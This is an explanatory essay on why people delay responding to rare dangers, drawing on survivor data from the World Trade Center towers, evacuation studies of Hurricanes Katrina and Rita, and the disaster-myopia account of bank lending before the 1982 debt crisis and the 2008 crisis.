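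### What people did before leaving

NIST measured the delay from the moment people knew something was wrong until they left their floor. In the lower and middle thirds of the North Tower, half the survivors had left within 3 minutes. On floors 77 to 91, nearer the impact, it took 5 minutes for half to leave. A few waited more than half an hour, which raised the averages to between 5 and 7 minutes. Gershon and colleagues found an average of 6 minutes in both towers and a maximum of 44.

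NIST asked what people had done in that time:

| Activity before leaving | North Tower | South Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to others | 70% | 75% |
| Gathered personal items | 46% | 57% |
| Helped others | 30% | 34% |
| Searched for others | 23% | 32% |
| Talked on the telephone | 16% | 16% |
| Continued working | 3% | 6% |

Ripley's claim that at least 70% of survivors spoke to others before trying to leave is accurate, within the survey's margin of error of up to five points. However, "talked to others" could mean a long discussion or a shout of "Get out!" on the way to the door. Only 28% of survivors in the North Tower and 18% in the South Tower said they had looked for more information, and about four in ten of those did not find what they wanted.

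Few people carried on as if nothing had happened. Fear of losing pay seems to have mattered less than it once did. During a bomb threat in 1977, many workers were reluctant to leave the towers because employers had docked their wages for earlier evacuations. In the Columbia survey, only 0.5% of respondents said this fear had made them reluctant to leave in 2001, and 5% said they had not wanted to waste time on a false alarm. About a quarter of respondents had heard false fire alarms at least once a month.

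### What predicted a longer delay

In NIST's statistical model of the North Tower, the best predictors of a late start to evacuation were being on a higher floor, encountering signs such as smoke or damage, and looking for more information. People near the impact more often had to dig out a blocked door, help an injured colleague or find a passable stairwell, which helps explain why smoke and damage went with longer delays. A long delay on the 85th floor is therefore poor evidence of complacency.

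The Columbia team reported its results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. People who at first judged the situation serious had 3.78 times the odds of quickly starting to evacuate, compared with those who did not. If half of the others started quickly, about 79% of those who judged it serious would have done so.

Some of the other results are close to true by definition. People who did two or more things such as making calls, collecting belongings or finishing work had about three times the odds of starting late, but those things take time. Members of fire safety teams, whose job was to check that others had gone, also started later (odds ratio 1.67). One fire warden in the South Tower had already walked down several floors before remembering the role and taking a lift back up.

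South Tower respondents who heard an announcement had 1.51 times the odds of starting their evacuation late. The announcement probably delayed some people, and many survivors told NIST that it had. Leaving early could also explain the association, because people who had left the building before 9:00 could not hear the announcement.

Studies have produced different results on whether feeling at risk made people leave sooner. Kinateder and colleagues compared them. In the NIST interviews, perceived risk had almost no direct effect on delay. In an analysis of 240 HEED interviews, people who felt at high risk were more likely to respond early. Differences in the questions may partly explain this. The NIST analysis used a yes-or-no question about whether other people were in danger of being killed, while HEED interviewers asked people to rate their own risk on a seven-point scale.

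Another study in the review, of 1,139 survivors, suggests a further explanation. People who saw either little risk or a great deal of it were less likely to look for information than those in between. Some worry may lead people to check what is happening, while strong fear may lead them to leave right away. A statistical model that assumes a straight-line relationship could miss both effects.

### Survivors of the 1993 bombing

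Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center before, in February 1993, and 16% of the survivors NIST interviewed had been there. Some people drew opposite lessons from that attack. One person in the North Tower felt it sway and heard a colleague say, "They did it again." Another, somewhere between the 70th and 79th floors, gave the bombing as a reason to stay: "I was there in 93, and I wanted to wait for some directions."

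During the 1993 bombing, which affected the South Tower less, 69% of these survivors in that tower had waited before leaving, compared with 30% in the North Tower. Most thought afterwards that they had decided correctly, including three-quarters of those from the South Tower. Those who had waited safely in 1993 had some reason to wait again in 2001.

In 2001, 6% of South Tower survivors named their memory of the 1993 bombing as the main reason they left. The Columbia survey included earlier evacuations in a ten-item scale of experience and knowledge of the building, and scores on the scale did not predict how soon people started to leave. This is a weak test of the bombing's effect, because the other nine items covered things like knowing where the exits were. The changes managers made to the towers after the bombing probably helped more people than the memory of it did. Survivors often said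 the glow-in-the-dark markings in the stairwells helped them.

### Milling and emergent norms

Milling, the checking that forms the PADM's information-seeking loop, takes its name from the restless movement of cattle. In *Collective Behavior* (1957), Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian set out their emergent norm theory, which explains why people mill.

Emergent norm theory starts with a situation that the usual rules do not cover. An office has rules for ordinary work and fire drills, but few for a plane hitting the building next door. People look at one another and ask what is happening. Somebody suggests an interpretation or starts to act, others support or resist it, and one view comes to seem right. This view, the emergent norm, defines what is happening and what a sensible person should do about it. People who privately doubt it may still go along.

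NIST's interviews include several moments when people had to choose between waiting for instructions or help and acting on their own. On a floor in the 60s of the North Tower, people were working out what to do when a secretary asked, "Aren't we supposed to wait for an announcement?" In another group in the same tower, one survivor was inclined to break a window and wait for help, but one or two others insisted on leaving.

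The theory also fits the Columbia finding that about a third of respondents left in a crowd behind an emergent leader, someone who took charge with or without an official role. Respondents described these leaders as calm, directive and knowledgeable. People who followed one had about 1.5 times the odds of starting late, perhaps because groups take time to assemble, or because people who were already hesitating needed a leader.

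### The smoke-filled room

A laboratory experiment shows how a group can settle on the wrong interpretation. Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked male students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. Smoke then began to come through a vent in the wall. The experimenters waited up to six minutes to see whether anybody would report it, in three conditions:

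| Who was in the room | Result |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% reported the smoke (18 of 24) |
| One student with two actors who ignored it | 10% reported it (1 of 10) |
| Three students | Somebody reported it in 38% of groups (3 of 8) |

The third result is worse than it looks because any of the three students in a group could have reported the smoke. If each had acted as he would have alone, the chance that none of them reported it would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 2%, so someone should have reported it in about 98% of the groups.

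Students who did nothing later said they had thought the smoke was steam, air-conditioning vapour, smog or a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Latané and Darley argued that each student had tried to look calm while checking the others' reactions, and had taken the others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong.

The students in all three conditions saw the same smoke, so normalcy bias, if it is a fixed tendency in each person to see danger as normal, cannot explain why so many more of them acted when alone. However, the experiment had few groups. The students were also strangers who mostly kept quiet, while people in the towers were among colleagues, and most of them talked.

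### What milling cost and gained

For most people in the towers, a few minutes of milling made no difference to whether they lived. The North Tower stood for 102 minutes after the impact, and survivors in the Columbia study took an average of 40 minutes to get out. NIST estimated that 107 of the roughly 7,500 people below the North Tower's 92nd floor died. Some of the 107 had no clear way out or could not walk down unaided, so milling can't account for all of these deaths.

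The towers were less than half full that morning, which gave people time to spare. NIST estimated that with 19,800 people in each building, about 14,000 would not have gotten out. Until the South Tower fell, about 90 people a minute left the North Tower by the stairs. At that rate, if everyone in a full tower had started five minutes later, about 450 fewer people would have reached the ground before the collapse.

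Milling also spread the warning. Half of the Columbia respondents gave "someone told me to leave" as a reason for going, and 42% had got information face to face. Conversations delayed one woman on a floor in the 60s of the South Tower, who comforted a secretary, looked out of the windows, heard the announcement and phoned her mother and husband. She got ready to leave only after two colleagues told her that people were jumping from the other tower.

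The benefit of calling to check depends on who answers. Before the second plane struck, some Port Authority officers told South Tower callers to leave. Emergency operators, however, generally followed their standard instructions and told people to stay and wait for rescue.

### The upper floors of the South Tower

A few minutes could decide whether people above the 78th floor of the South Tower survived. They had to get below that floor before the second plane hit at 9:02:59, though nobody there knew it. People walking down the tower took about 30 seconds a floor on average. At that pace, the walk from the 100th floor to the 77th took eleven and a half minutes, so somebody on the 100th could wait about five minutes after the first plane hit before starting down. The average delay among survivors was six minutes. From the 90th floor, the walk took six and a half minutes, which left about ten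 minutes to start down.

Lifts were faster than the stairs, and a third of the survivors from the upper part of the South Tower used one. About 75% of the people who had been above the 78th floor got below the impact area in time. But people changed lifts on the 78th floor, and many were waiting there when the plane hit.

NIST's figures imply that about 640 people were still on the 78th floor or higher when the second plane hit the South Tower. Only 18 of them got out, and one of those died of injuries days later. Half of the 18 had been on the 97th floor or above when the first plane hit the North Tower, and had come down at least fifteen floors before the second impact. At that point, twelve of the 18 were on the 78th floor and none was above the 84th. One damaged stairwell was still passable, but people higher up may never have known.

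Survivors from the top third of the South Tower reported an average delay of about 4 minutes, compared with 7 for the middle third. This does not show that people at the top acted faster, because most of those who delayed longest there died and are missing from the average.

It is harder to judge whether the people who stayed underreacted. They had no reason to expect a second plane, and shortly before it hit, building staff had announced that they were safe. The announcement deserves more criticism, because it gave a definite assurance when nobody yet knew what was happening.

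### Codes, drills and later research

Two-thirds of the people NIST interviewed had joined a fire drill in the previous year, but 82% of those shown the nearest stairwell during a drill had not entered it. A 1973 New York law barred employers and building managers from requiring people to enter the stairwells during drills. In 2002, Chicago instead required two drills a year, in which people may have to enter the stairs and start down.

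New York's Local Law 26 of 2004 required tall office buildings to have luminous stairwell markings and emergency action plans that cover both full evacuation and staying put. The 2009 edition of the International Building Code, a model for many US state and city codes, added an extra stairway for most non-residential buildings over 420 feet and set a minimum distance between stairways in tall buildings. It also allowed the use of specially protected lifts for evacuation.

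Advice to stay put remained dangerous when a fire did not develop as planners expected. At Grenfell Tower in London in June 2017, residents received that advice for more than an hour and a half after the first emergency call, and 72 people died. The public inquiry concluded in 2019 that an earlier order to evacuate would probably have saved lives.

Later experiments support Latané and Darley's main finding but also show that other people can speed up a response. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (2016), Max Kinateder and William Warren set off a fire alarm while 150 participants worked on a task, alone or with a bystander who was secretly part of the experiment. Compared with people who were alone, participants were less likely to leave if the bystander ignored the alarm and more likely if the bystander walked out. Both effects appeared in a real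 room and a virtual one, though the passive bystander had less influence in the virtual room.

Kinateder and colleagues noted in 2015 that many computer models of evacuation still left out social interaction and people's psychology before they leave, although this delay can last as long as the walk to safety.

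## Hurricane Katrina, 2005

Before Hurricane Katrina in August 2005, the people of New Orleans had almost two days of official warnings, compared with the minutes people in the World Trade Center had to decide whether to leave. Many residents of New Orleans still stayed. A common explanation is that they had survived Hurricane Betsy in 1965, Hurricane Camille in 1969 or a milder storm since, and expected to survive this one too. If that is right, experience of a hazard can make people less cautious, whereas under the PADM it should make them see more danger.

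### The forecast and the order to leave

*Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (Huang, 2014) describes the official warnings. The National Hurricane Center issued a hurricane watch, meaning that hurricane conditions were possible, at 10 a.m. on Saturday 27 August, and the more urgent hurricane warning late that night. Katrina reached Category 5, the highest category, on Sunday, then weakened to Category 3 before striking the Louisiana coast at 6:10 a.m. on Monday. On Saturday, the mayor of New Orleans, Ray Nagin, urged people to leave, but he made the evacuation mandatory only on Sunday morning, less than a day before landfall.

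Louisiana's evacuation plan advised people in the most exposed areas to leave 50 hours before storm winds arrived, and people in the last zone to leave 30 hours before. The hurricane watch came only 44 hours before landfall, and strong winds arrive well ahead of a hurricane's centre. Anyone in the most exposed areas who waited for the watch was already late, and the city's mandatory evacuation order came too late even for the last zone.

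Floodwalls then failed in several places, and water up to five metres deep covered 80% of New Orleans, according to *Mental health framework*, a paper on the city after the storm. Katrina killed 1,833 people in all.

More than 1.2 million people had received an evacuation order, but Huang notes that no clear record shows how many left. In a postal survey of Jefferson and St. Charles, two nearby parishes (Louisiana's counties), 86% of the households that replied had evacuated. The share in New Orleans could have been quite different. The survey began four months after the storm, could not reach people whose addresses were no longer valid, and drew 81% of its replies from homeowners.

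### The people who stayed

For *Why Did They "Choose" to Stay?* (2009), Stephens, Hamedani and colleagues interviewed 79 survivors three months after Katrina. They recruited participants through a government mailing list, flyers and online advertisements, so the sample was not random.

| | Left before the storm (38 people) | Stayed (41 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Owned a vehicle | 100% | 54% |
| Average personal income | $35,000 | $19,500 |
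| Born in New Orleans | 49% | 78% |
| Talked about assessing the risk | 79% | 32% |
| Talked about underestimating the storm | 58% | 88% |

The last row gives the popular explanation some support. One survivor remembered expecting the storm to miss because "it always passes through". But more than half of the people who left had also underestimated Katrina.

The two groups differed more sharply in whether they had a vehicle. All 19 people without one stayed, compared with 22 of the 60 who had one. About 36 of the 41 people who stayed talked about underestimating the storm and 19 had no vehicle, so at least 14 must have had both problems. Understanding the danger better would have helped those 14 only if somebody had also offered them a way out.

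Survivors drew different lessons from Betsy, and one cited it as a reason for feeling unsafe as Katrina approached. The average stayer was about 46, and had been about six when Betsy flooded parts of the city and nine or ten when Camille struck. Milder and more recent storms may have shaped stayers' expectations more. A large share of stayers were born in New Orleans, which fits the idea that long local experience made people less cautious, but people who have always lived in one city may also have fewer friends elsewhere to stay with.

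Officials quickly blamed the people who stayed. Michael Brown, the head of FEMA, attributed much of the death toll to people who "chose not to leave". To see whether others agreed, Stephens and colleagues asked 461 people who had watched the disaster or helped with relief to give three words describing those who stayed. Of the descriptions, 52% mentioned a lack of money, transport or other resources, but 27% included words such as "stubborn", and 15% included words such as "stupid".

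The same observers read about two fictional families. One went to stay with a friend in another state, while the other had no close friends or relatives outside the danger area and stayed at home. The observers rated how much sense each decision made on a scale from 1 to 4. Leaving scored 3.87 and staying scored 2.65. People can evidently know about a practical obstacle to leaving and still see staying as poor judgement.

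Stephens and colleagues argue that those who stayed acted in ways that suited people with few resources. In the interviews, stayers talked more often than leavers about being strong (49% against 21%), keeping their faith (51% against 24%) and their connection to others (66% against 21%). This is good evidence that stayers did not see themselves as passive, but weaker evidence about why they stayed because, as Stephens and colleagues acknowledge, living through the flood probably strengthened these themes.

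### Whether experience predicts leaving

Huang combined the results of studies published since 1991, giving more weight to larger samples. This could test whether experience usually makes people stay, which interviews after one hurricane cannot show. The table shows the average correlations for people facing real hurricanes. A positive number means that households with that characteristic were more likely to leave.

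| Characteristic | Samples | Average correlation with leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Received an official warning | 16 | 0.36 |
| Saw friends or neighbours leave | 8 | 0.32 |
| Lived in a risk area | 18 | 0.17 |
| Had previous hurricane experience | 17 | 0.02 |
| Had evacuated "unnecessarily" before | 5 | −0.06 |

Suppose half of all households receive an official warning and half of all households leave. A correlation of 0.36 then means that 68% of the warned households leave, compared with 32% of the others. A correlation of 0.02 for previous experience would likewise mean that 51% of households with experience leave, compared with 49% of those without it.

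*Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) is a version of this review covering 38 studies of real hurricanes and 11 of hypothetical ones. The consistent predictors of evacuation it lists include official warnings, living in a mobile home, other people's behaviour and the expectation of severe personal harm, but not experience.

Experience may still matter in some cases, even though the average effect is close to zero. Of the 17 samples in Huang's dissertation, four showed that people with experience were significantly more likely to leave, one showed that they were less likely, and 12 showed no clear difference. The results also varied far more than chance would explain. The usual test for variation between studies gave a value of 133, compared with the roughly 16 expected if experience had the same effect everywhere.

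One likely reason is that people draw different lessons from different kinds of hurricane experience. A family whose house came through a hurricane undamaged may conclude that staying is safe, while one that lost its roof may conclude the opposite. A family that spent fourteen hours in traffic to escape a storm that went elsewhere may mainly remember how hard it was to evacuate.

These lessons can cancel out in a survey. Suppose 50% of households with no hurricane experience evacuate. Among experienced households, 40% of those that escaped damage evacuate, as do 60% of those that suffered it. If the two experienced groups are the same size, 50% of experienced households evacuate overall, and a researcher who asks only whether people have been through a hurricane will find no effect.

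Even the evidence that unnecessary evacuations discourage later ones is weak. In four of the five samples, people who had left for nothing appeared less likely to leave again, but the average effect was small and could have been zero. Dow and Cutter similarly found that earlier false alarms had little influence on evacuation decisions in the Carolinas.

### Testing the PADM on Katrina and Rita

Hurricane Rita struck near the border of Texas and Louisiana less than four weeks after Katrina. Researchers from Texas A&M University surveyed 1,007 households in Texas and 270 in the two Louisiana parishes about the storm. In *Toward a multi-stage model of hurricane evacuation decision*, Huang, Lindell and Prater (2017) used the answers to test a version of the PADM in which cues, warnings and experience shape the threat people expect, which shapes the harm they expect, which in turn shapes their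 decision to leave.

The results broadly fitted the model. After controlling for other factors, Huang's dissertation found that each extra point on a five-point scale of expected wind impacts, including injury and lost services, nearly doubled the odds of leaving. Each extra point for expected obstacles, such as looting, expense and traffic accidents, cut the odds by about a third.

A simple comparison would have missed the effect of obstacles, because their correlation with leaving was almost zero (0.02). People who expected worse damage were more inclined to leave, but they also tended to worry more about the obstacles, which held them back. The two effects roughly cancelled out until the analysis separated them.

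The findings on past experience largely matched the Protective Action Decision Model (PADM). People who gave more weight to past hurricanes tended to expect a more threatening storm (a correlation of 0.25) and were slightly more likely to evacuate (0.14). Experience had no significant effect of its own on evacuation once the analysis controlled for these expectations and the other factors.

Official warnings made people more likely to leave, even after allowing for the harm they expected from the storm. Huang suggests that some people follow an official warning without first working out how the storm would affect them. If so, a clear order can get people to leave when an explanation of the danger has not, which makes the delay in ordering New Orleans to evacuate more serious.

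These surveys are still a poor test of the claim about Betsy and Camille. They asked how much weight people had given to past hurricanes, but not what had happened in them. Someone who stayed because the last storm did no damage and someone who left because it destroyed their roof could both have answered "to a very great extent". Also, nearly four in five respondents were Texans, who had just seen what happened to New Orleans.

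The respondents also had to remember, months afterwards, what they had expected. The psychologist Roxane Cohen Silver and her colleagues avoided this problem in a study of Hurricane Irma in Florida by surveying more than 1,600 people in the 60 hours before landfall and again four to six weeks later. In their initial analyses, how much risk people thought they faced was the strongest predictor of whether they left. Some respondents disagreed with emergency agencies about whether they lived in a high-risk area, so they may have believed the forecast without believing that it applied to their own street.

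Recognizing a risk may not be enough to make people evacuate. In *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?*, a survey about a hypothetical hurricane, people's intentions to leave depended most on their beliefs that staying home could get them hurt and that evacuating would protect them. Surviving several storms at home could weaken the second belief, called response efficacy, even in someone who takes the forecast seriously.

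### How people interpret a near miss

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, studied one kind of experience more closely: the near miss, which they define as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but did not, because of good luck. A house has had a near miss if it survived because the hurricane weakened just before arriving, but not if it survived because its owner had strengthened the roof.

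According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, people who had experienced a near miss involving flooding or a possible hurricane took less protective action when facing another threat. The researchers studied both professional risk experts and the public, and expertise evidently did not remove the effect.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined how people interpret near misses, in settings that included a household in the path of a hurricane and a threatened Caribbean cruise. Dillon later summarized this research in *Close encounters*, which calls a near miss "resilient" when people see a disaster that they avoided and conclude that they are safe, and "vulnerable" when they see a disaster that almost happened.

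The same hurricane can lead a family to prepare less or more for the next one, depending on what they notice. If they notice only that their house is intact, they will probably prepare less. If they also see that a large tree fell a metre from the bedroom, they will probably prepare more. Dillon reports that, in the research, information about how close the harm came counteracted the false reassurance of escaping it.

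Dillon thinks that near misses change how dangerous a hurricane feels more than how likely people think it is. In the cost-loss rule, this means people lower their estimate of the loss L but not of the probability p. A forecaster who repeats that the chance of a hurricane is 30% is then telling them something they already accept. It may help more to describe what would have happened if the last storm had not turned away.

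People also differ in which lesson they tend to draw from a near miss. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale that measures this tendency, developed with 298 people recruited online. Scores predicted how people responded to an imagined near miss. Nobody has shown that the scale would have predicted who stayed in New Orleans.

Some loss of caution after a harmless storm is reasonable. Suppose a family thinks its house is equally likely to be sheltered, with a 10% chance of serious damage in a hurricane, or exposed, with a 50% chance. Its overall estimate is 30%. If one hurricane does no damage, the house is more likely to be sheltered, so the estimate should fall to about 24%. After three harmless hurricanes it should be about 16%, which the family would be wrong to treat as zero. If the family knew that each storm had missed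 the town, it should not lower its estimate at all, because those storms gave no evidence of how well the house would withstand a hurricane.

How much New Orleans residents could learn from an earlier storm depended on its strength, its path and the state of the levees at the time. A resident whose street had stayed dry in several weaker hurricanes knew little about what Katrina would do if the floodwalls failed.

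The size of the near-miss effect in a real hurricane is unclear. In Huang's review, storm strength correlated more strongly with people's decisions in hypothetical studies (0.31) than in real ones (0.07), while official warnings correlated less strongly in hypothetical studies (0.15) than in real ones (0.36). People seem to focus on the storm when they imagine a hurricane, but also respond to orders when they face one. Experiments could therefore exaggerate how much people's own interpretations of the last hurricane affect their decisions. Near misses plausibly explain why some people stayed during Katrina, but no survey has measured how many stayed for that reason.

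### Hurricane Pam and the evacuation for Rita

Officials had less excuse for surprise than residents. In July 2004, a year before Katrina, federal, state and local agencies held an exercise in Louisiana in which an imaginary storm, "Hurricane Pam", flooded New Orleans, a city that had grown behind its levees. Even so, some residents had no way to leave when Katrina came.

Texans received earlier notice of Rita. The hurricane watch came about 59 hours before landfall and the warning about 41 hours before, compared with 44 and a little over 30 for Katrina. More than two million people in Texas said they had left, in one of the largest evacuations in US history. In the survey, more than 90% of households evacuated in most coastal risk areas, compared with 78% in the inland counties near the point of landfall and 36% in inland parts of the Houston area.

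The memory of Katrina probably contributed to the evacuation before Hurricane Rita. But Rita had also reached Category 5 over the Gulf of Mexico, and forecasters at first expected it to strike near Houston. The city's mayor told everyone who had ever been flooded to leave. Because of that instruction, past flooding could predict who left even if it had not changed anyone's view of the danger.

Rita then moved east, and Houston escaped the worst after many families had already left. The evacuation itself was dangerous. Rita caused 120 deaths, most of them in Texas, and some of those who died were evacuating, including nursing-home residents whose bus caught fire near Dallas.

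Even so, leaving was a small risk for most people. If the evacuation had caused all 120 deaths, it would have killed about 6 per 100,000 of the two million people who left. Counting only lives, leaving was the better choice for a person at that average risk if staying carried more than a 0.006% chance of death. Households on the coast could easily have faced that much danger, though some well inland probably did not. A nursing-home resident who needed oxygen and constant care could face a much greater risk on the road than the average evacuee, so staying had to be more dangerous to justify moving them.

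## Disaster myopia in banking and the crisis of 2008

Disaster myopia is the tendency of lenders and investors to let their estimate of the probability of a rare crisis fall towards zero as time passes without one. Lenders draw on the crises they remember, just as people deciding whether to flee a hurricane draw on the storms they have lived through. Decades can pass between serious banking crises, so many of the people approving loans have never seen one. Disaster myopia is one explanation for the crisis of 2008, which began with losses on US mortgages. A rival explanation is that bankers knew the danger but had more to gain by carrying on.

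### Lending before the debt crisis of 1982

In the 1970s, large banks greatly increased their lending abroad. When several countries struggled to keep up their payments in 1982, some banks faced losses that could have ruined them. Eight of the ten largest US banks had lent more than their entire equity to five troubled countries, including Mexico and Brazil.

Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, explained disaster myopia with a two-step theory they had first set out in 1984. First, people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall an example, so their estimate falls as the last crisis recedes. Second, because managers have limited attention, they treat the probability as zero once their estimate drops below some threshold. Guttentag and Herring cited a survey of 3,000 homeowners in areas prone to floods or earthquakes, whose insurance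 decisions seemed to follow both steps.

A hypothetical bank puts the chance of a crisis at 4% a year just after one has happened. Its estimate halves every ten years, and its managers ignore anything below 1%. If the true chance stays at 2%, the bank is too cautious for the first ten years, and after twenty it sets nothing aside. Lowering the estimate over time can be reasonable, since Laplace's estimate also falls with every quiet year, but his formula never reaches zero.

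The record of foreign lending gave bankers little to worry about. Four decades had passed since the last wave of country defaults, and most of the people who remembered it had left the industry. In the 1970s, Citibank lost only 0.29% of its foreign loans a year, compared with 0.70% of its domestic loans. Bankers also thought they could get out in time because many of the loans were short-term. That can work for one bank with better information than the others, but a country in trouble cannot repay all its lenders at once.

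Guttentag and Herring admitted that nobody can prove disaster myopia. The true chance of a crisis is unknown, even after one has happened, so nobody can show that a bank's estimate was too low. They therefore looked for symptoms. Banks had routinely lent without adequate figures for a country's total foreign debt, which suggests that they had given little thought to default. However, loan officers whose pay depended on the current year's lending also had no reason to look for such figures.

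They also applied the theory to a danger that had not yet caused a crisis, the banks' growing dependence on short-term borrowing, much of it from one another. Lending between banks seized up in 2007 and 2008. This supports the theory only weakly, because they had not said when it would happen.

### What twenty quiet years do to a risk model

A bank that ignores its managers' memories and relies on data can make the same mistake. If the true chance of a crisis is 2% a year, the probability that a 20-year record contains none is:

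0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

So about two times in three, the data contain no crisis at all.

A hypothetical bank with loans of 100 loses up to 2 in an ordinary year and 15 in a crisis. It wants enough capital to survive all but the worst 1% of years. Because crises make up 2% of years, it needs capital of 15. But a model fitted only to ordinary years will estimate the worst loss at about 2, and a bank that holds only that much capital will fail in its first crisis. Using daily figures instead of yearly ones would not fix this, because the thousands of extra observations would all come from the same quiet period.

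In the remaining third of cases, the record contains at least one crisis, and the model's estimate of the yearly chance is 5% or more, which is too high. These errors cancel out across all possible histories, but banks in the same country share one history, so they tend to err in the same direction.

Competition makes the problem worse. The careful bank has to charge an extra 0.3 a year on its loans of 100 to cover a 2% annual chance of a crisis in which it loses 15. A rival that ignores crises can undercut it, and has a two-in-three chance of going twenty years without one. Guttentag and Herring thought this competition might drive prudent lenders out of the market.

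### Why the stress tests failed

Something very similar happened in Britain, according to *Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane, 2009), a speech by Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability. He blamed the "Golden Decade" from 1998 to 2007, when growth was unusually steady. Regulators required banks to simulate a once-in-25-years shock. The worst figure for economic growth in the 25 years before 2007 was −1.4%, but in data going back to 1857, the average once-in-25-years figure was −3.8%.

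Banks' own models had the same weakness. Many banks used "value at risk", an estimate of the loss that a firm should exceed only on, say, one day in ten. Haldane calculated it for a selection of UK banks from their share prices up to July 2007. Adding the data from the crisis raised the average by almost 60%. In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". The model was plainly wrong, because if daily losses followed the normal distribution, even a loss of 7.26 standard deviations should happen only about once in the age of the universe.

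Haldane thought myopia was only part of the explanation. Each bank's losses also depended on the health of other banks, which it could not see clearly, so even a bank with a perfect memory of past crises could have missed this risk. His estimate of a typical bank's risk rose by about 40% when he assumed that other banks were also in trouble.

### "This time is different"

One remedy for a short record is to look at other countries. With a 2% yearly chance of a crisis, twenty years in one country will probably contain none, but twenty years in 66 countries should contain about 26. In *This Time is Different*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2008) traced crises from England's default in the fourteenth century to the US mortgage crisis, which they called "hardly unique". They found that nearly all countries default repeatedly before becoming advanced economies. Their later book of the same name (Rogoff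 and Reinhart, 2009) covers 66 countries and describes experts saying before each crisis that the old rules of valuation no longer applied.

This is good evidence that crises are much more common than one country's recent past suggests, but weaker evidence that "this time is different" is a reliable sign of trouble, because testing that would require counting the booms in which experts said the same thing and no crisis followed.

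Past data can be a poor guide even when they include a crash. After the 2008 crisis, researchers tested how well models built only on data available in 2004 would have predicted foreclosures in Massachusetts, given the house prices that followed. One model used data from 1990 onward, which included a large fall in prices, and predicted only about a third of the foreclosures among people who bought homes in 2005 with subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit histories). Another used only the boom years from 2000 and predicted more than 60%. The subprime borrowers in the longer record were less like those of 2005.

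### Analysts who saw what a crash would do

The Massachusetts test comes from Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, who wanted to know which mistake investors had made. They split the growth in foreclosures (f) over time (t) into two parts, where p is the price of houses:

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

Investors could have misjudged how strongly foreclosures respond to house prices (df/dp) or how those prices change over time (dp/dt).

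To find out, they read what analysts at five large banks had written between 2004 and 2006. In August 2005, analysts at one bank published these scenarios for a typical set of subprime loans:

| Scenario | House-price growth | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 11% throughout | 15% |
| Unnamed | 8% throughout | 15% |
| Base | Slows to 5% by the end of 2005 | 50% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then 5% | 15% |
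| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then 5% | 5% |

The analysts estimated that the meltdown scenario would wipe out 17.1% of the money lent. House prices then fell slightly faster than in that scenario, and by 2008 the implied losses on comparable loans were between 17% and 22%. The pessimistic scenario, in which prices stopped rising, would have wiped out 11.1%, according to a later paper quoted by Econlib (2013). The paper identifies the bank as Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt in September 2008.

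So these analysts got df/dp almost exactly right. Their mistake, if they made one, was in estimating the chance that prices would fall. Analysts at another of the banks called a national decline "remote" and noted that US house prices had not fallen over a full year since at least 1992. But even if the chance of a fall were 2% each year, fourteen years would pass without one about three-quarters of the time.

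The rating agency Standard & Poor's modelled a severe fall in house prices but underestimated the damage. It expected losses of only 5.8% and no downgrades of investment-grade securities. Analysts at one bank objected that their loss estimate for the same scenario was more than twice as high.

A single crash can't show that 5% was too low an estimate of the chance of a meltdown, since events with a 5% chance do happen. Gerardi and colleagues take no position on whether investors could have predicted the fall, and economists in 2005 disagreed about whether houses were overpriced. But even at 5%, an investor who earned an extra 1% over the life of a security and stood to lose 30% of its value in a meltdown would lose money on average, because the expected loss was 1.5% (0.05 × 30%). The analysts did not discuss the consequences of a meltdown in their report, although their tables implied defaults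 and downgrades even among highly rated securities. They estimated a 5% chance but treated it much like zero, which is Guttentag and Herring's second step.

### Neglected risk

*Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2010) models how a market behaves when investors neglect an unlikely outcome. The investors want safe income, and banks create securities that look safe but are exposed to the neglected risk.

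Suppose a pool of mortgages will pay at least $90 in every outcome investors consider, but only $60 if house prices fall across the country, an outcome they neglect. A bank can then sell them $90 of "safe" securities from the pool, $30 more than if they had taken such a fall into account. When investors notice the risk, they rush back to traditional safe assets such as government bonds, and the people trying to sell the securities are the ones who least wanted to take a risk.

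This model adds to Guttentag and Herring's account of disaster myopia, in which banks take on too much exposure to an existing danger. Here, neglecting the danger also leads banks to create more of the dangerous securities, and the market can become fragile even if nobody has borrowed to invest. The 2005 scenarios fit the model only loosely, because those analysts had included a fall in prices in their table but did not pursue it further.

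### Limited liability, bonuses and rescues

Bankers could also have taken the same risks with an accurate view of the danger. Consider a bank with 5 of its shareholders' money and 95 that it has borrowed. A new line of business would earn it an extra 1 in a normal year, but has a 5% chance of losing 25. On average it loses money:

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 25 = −0.30

Shareholders have limited liability, so the most they can lose is their 5. For them the same business is profitable:

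0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = +0.70

The remaining 20 falls on the bank's lenders, or on taxpayers if the government steps in. Lenders who expect a rescue have little reason to charge the bank more for the risk. A trader paid a yearly bonus may do even better, since he keeps the bonuses from the good years.

A few years before the crisis, Haldane was present when officials asked a group of banks why their stress tests were so mild. One banker answered that nobody had any incentive to run severe tests and show them to management. In a shock that bad, they would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway. The other bankers looked at their shoes. This is only one remark, but the banker made it before the crisis and had no interest in admitting it.

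Guttentag and Herring treated pay and expected rescues both as direct causes of excessive lending and as reasons for not looking into the risk. Misjudgement and bad incentives both lead a bank to lend too much, so its losses cannot show which explanation is correct.
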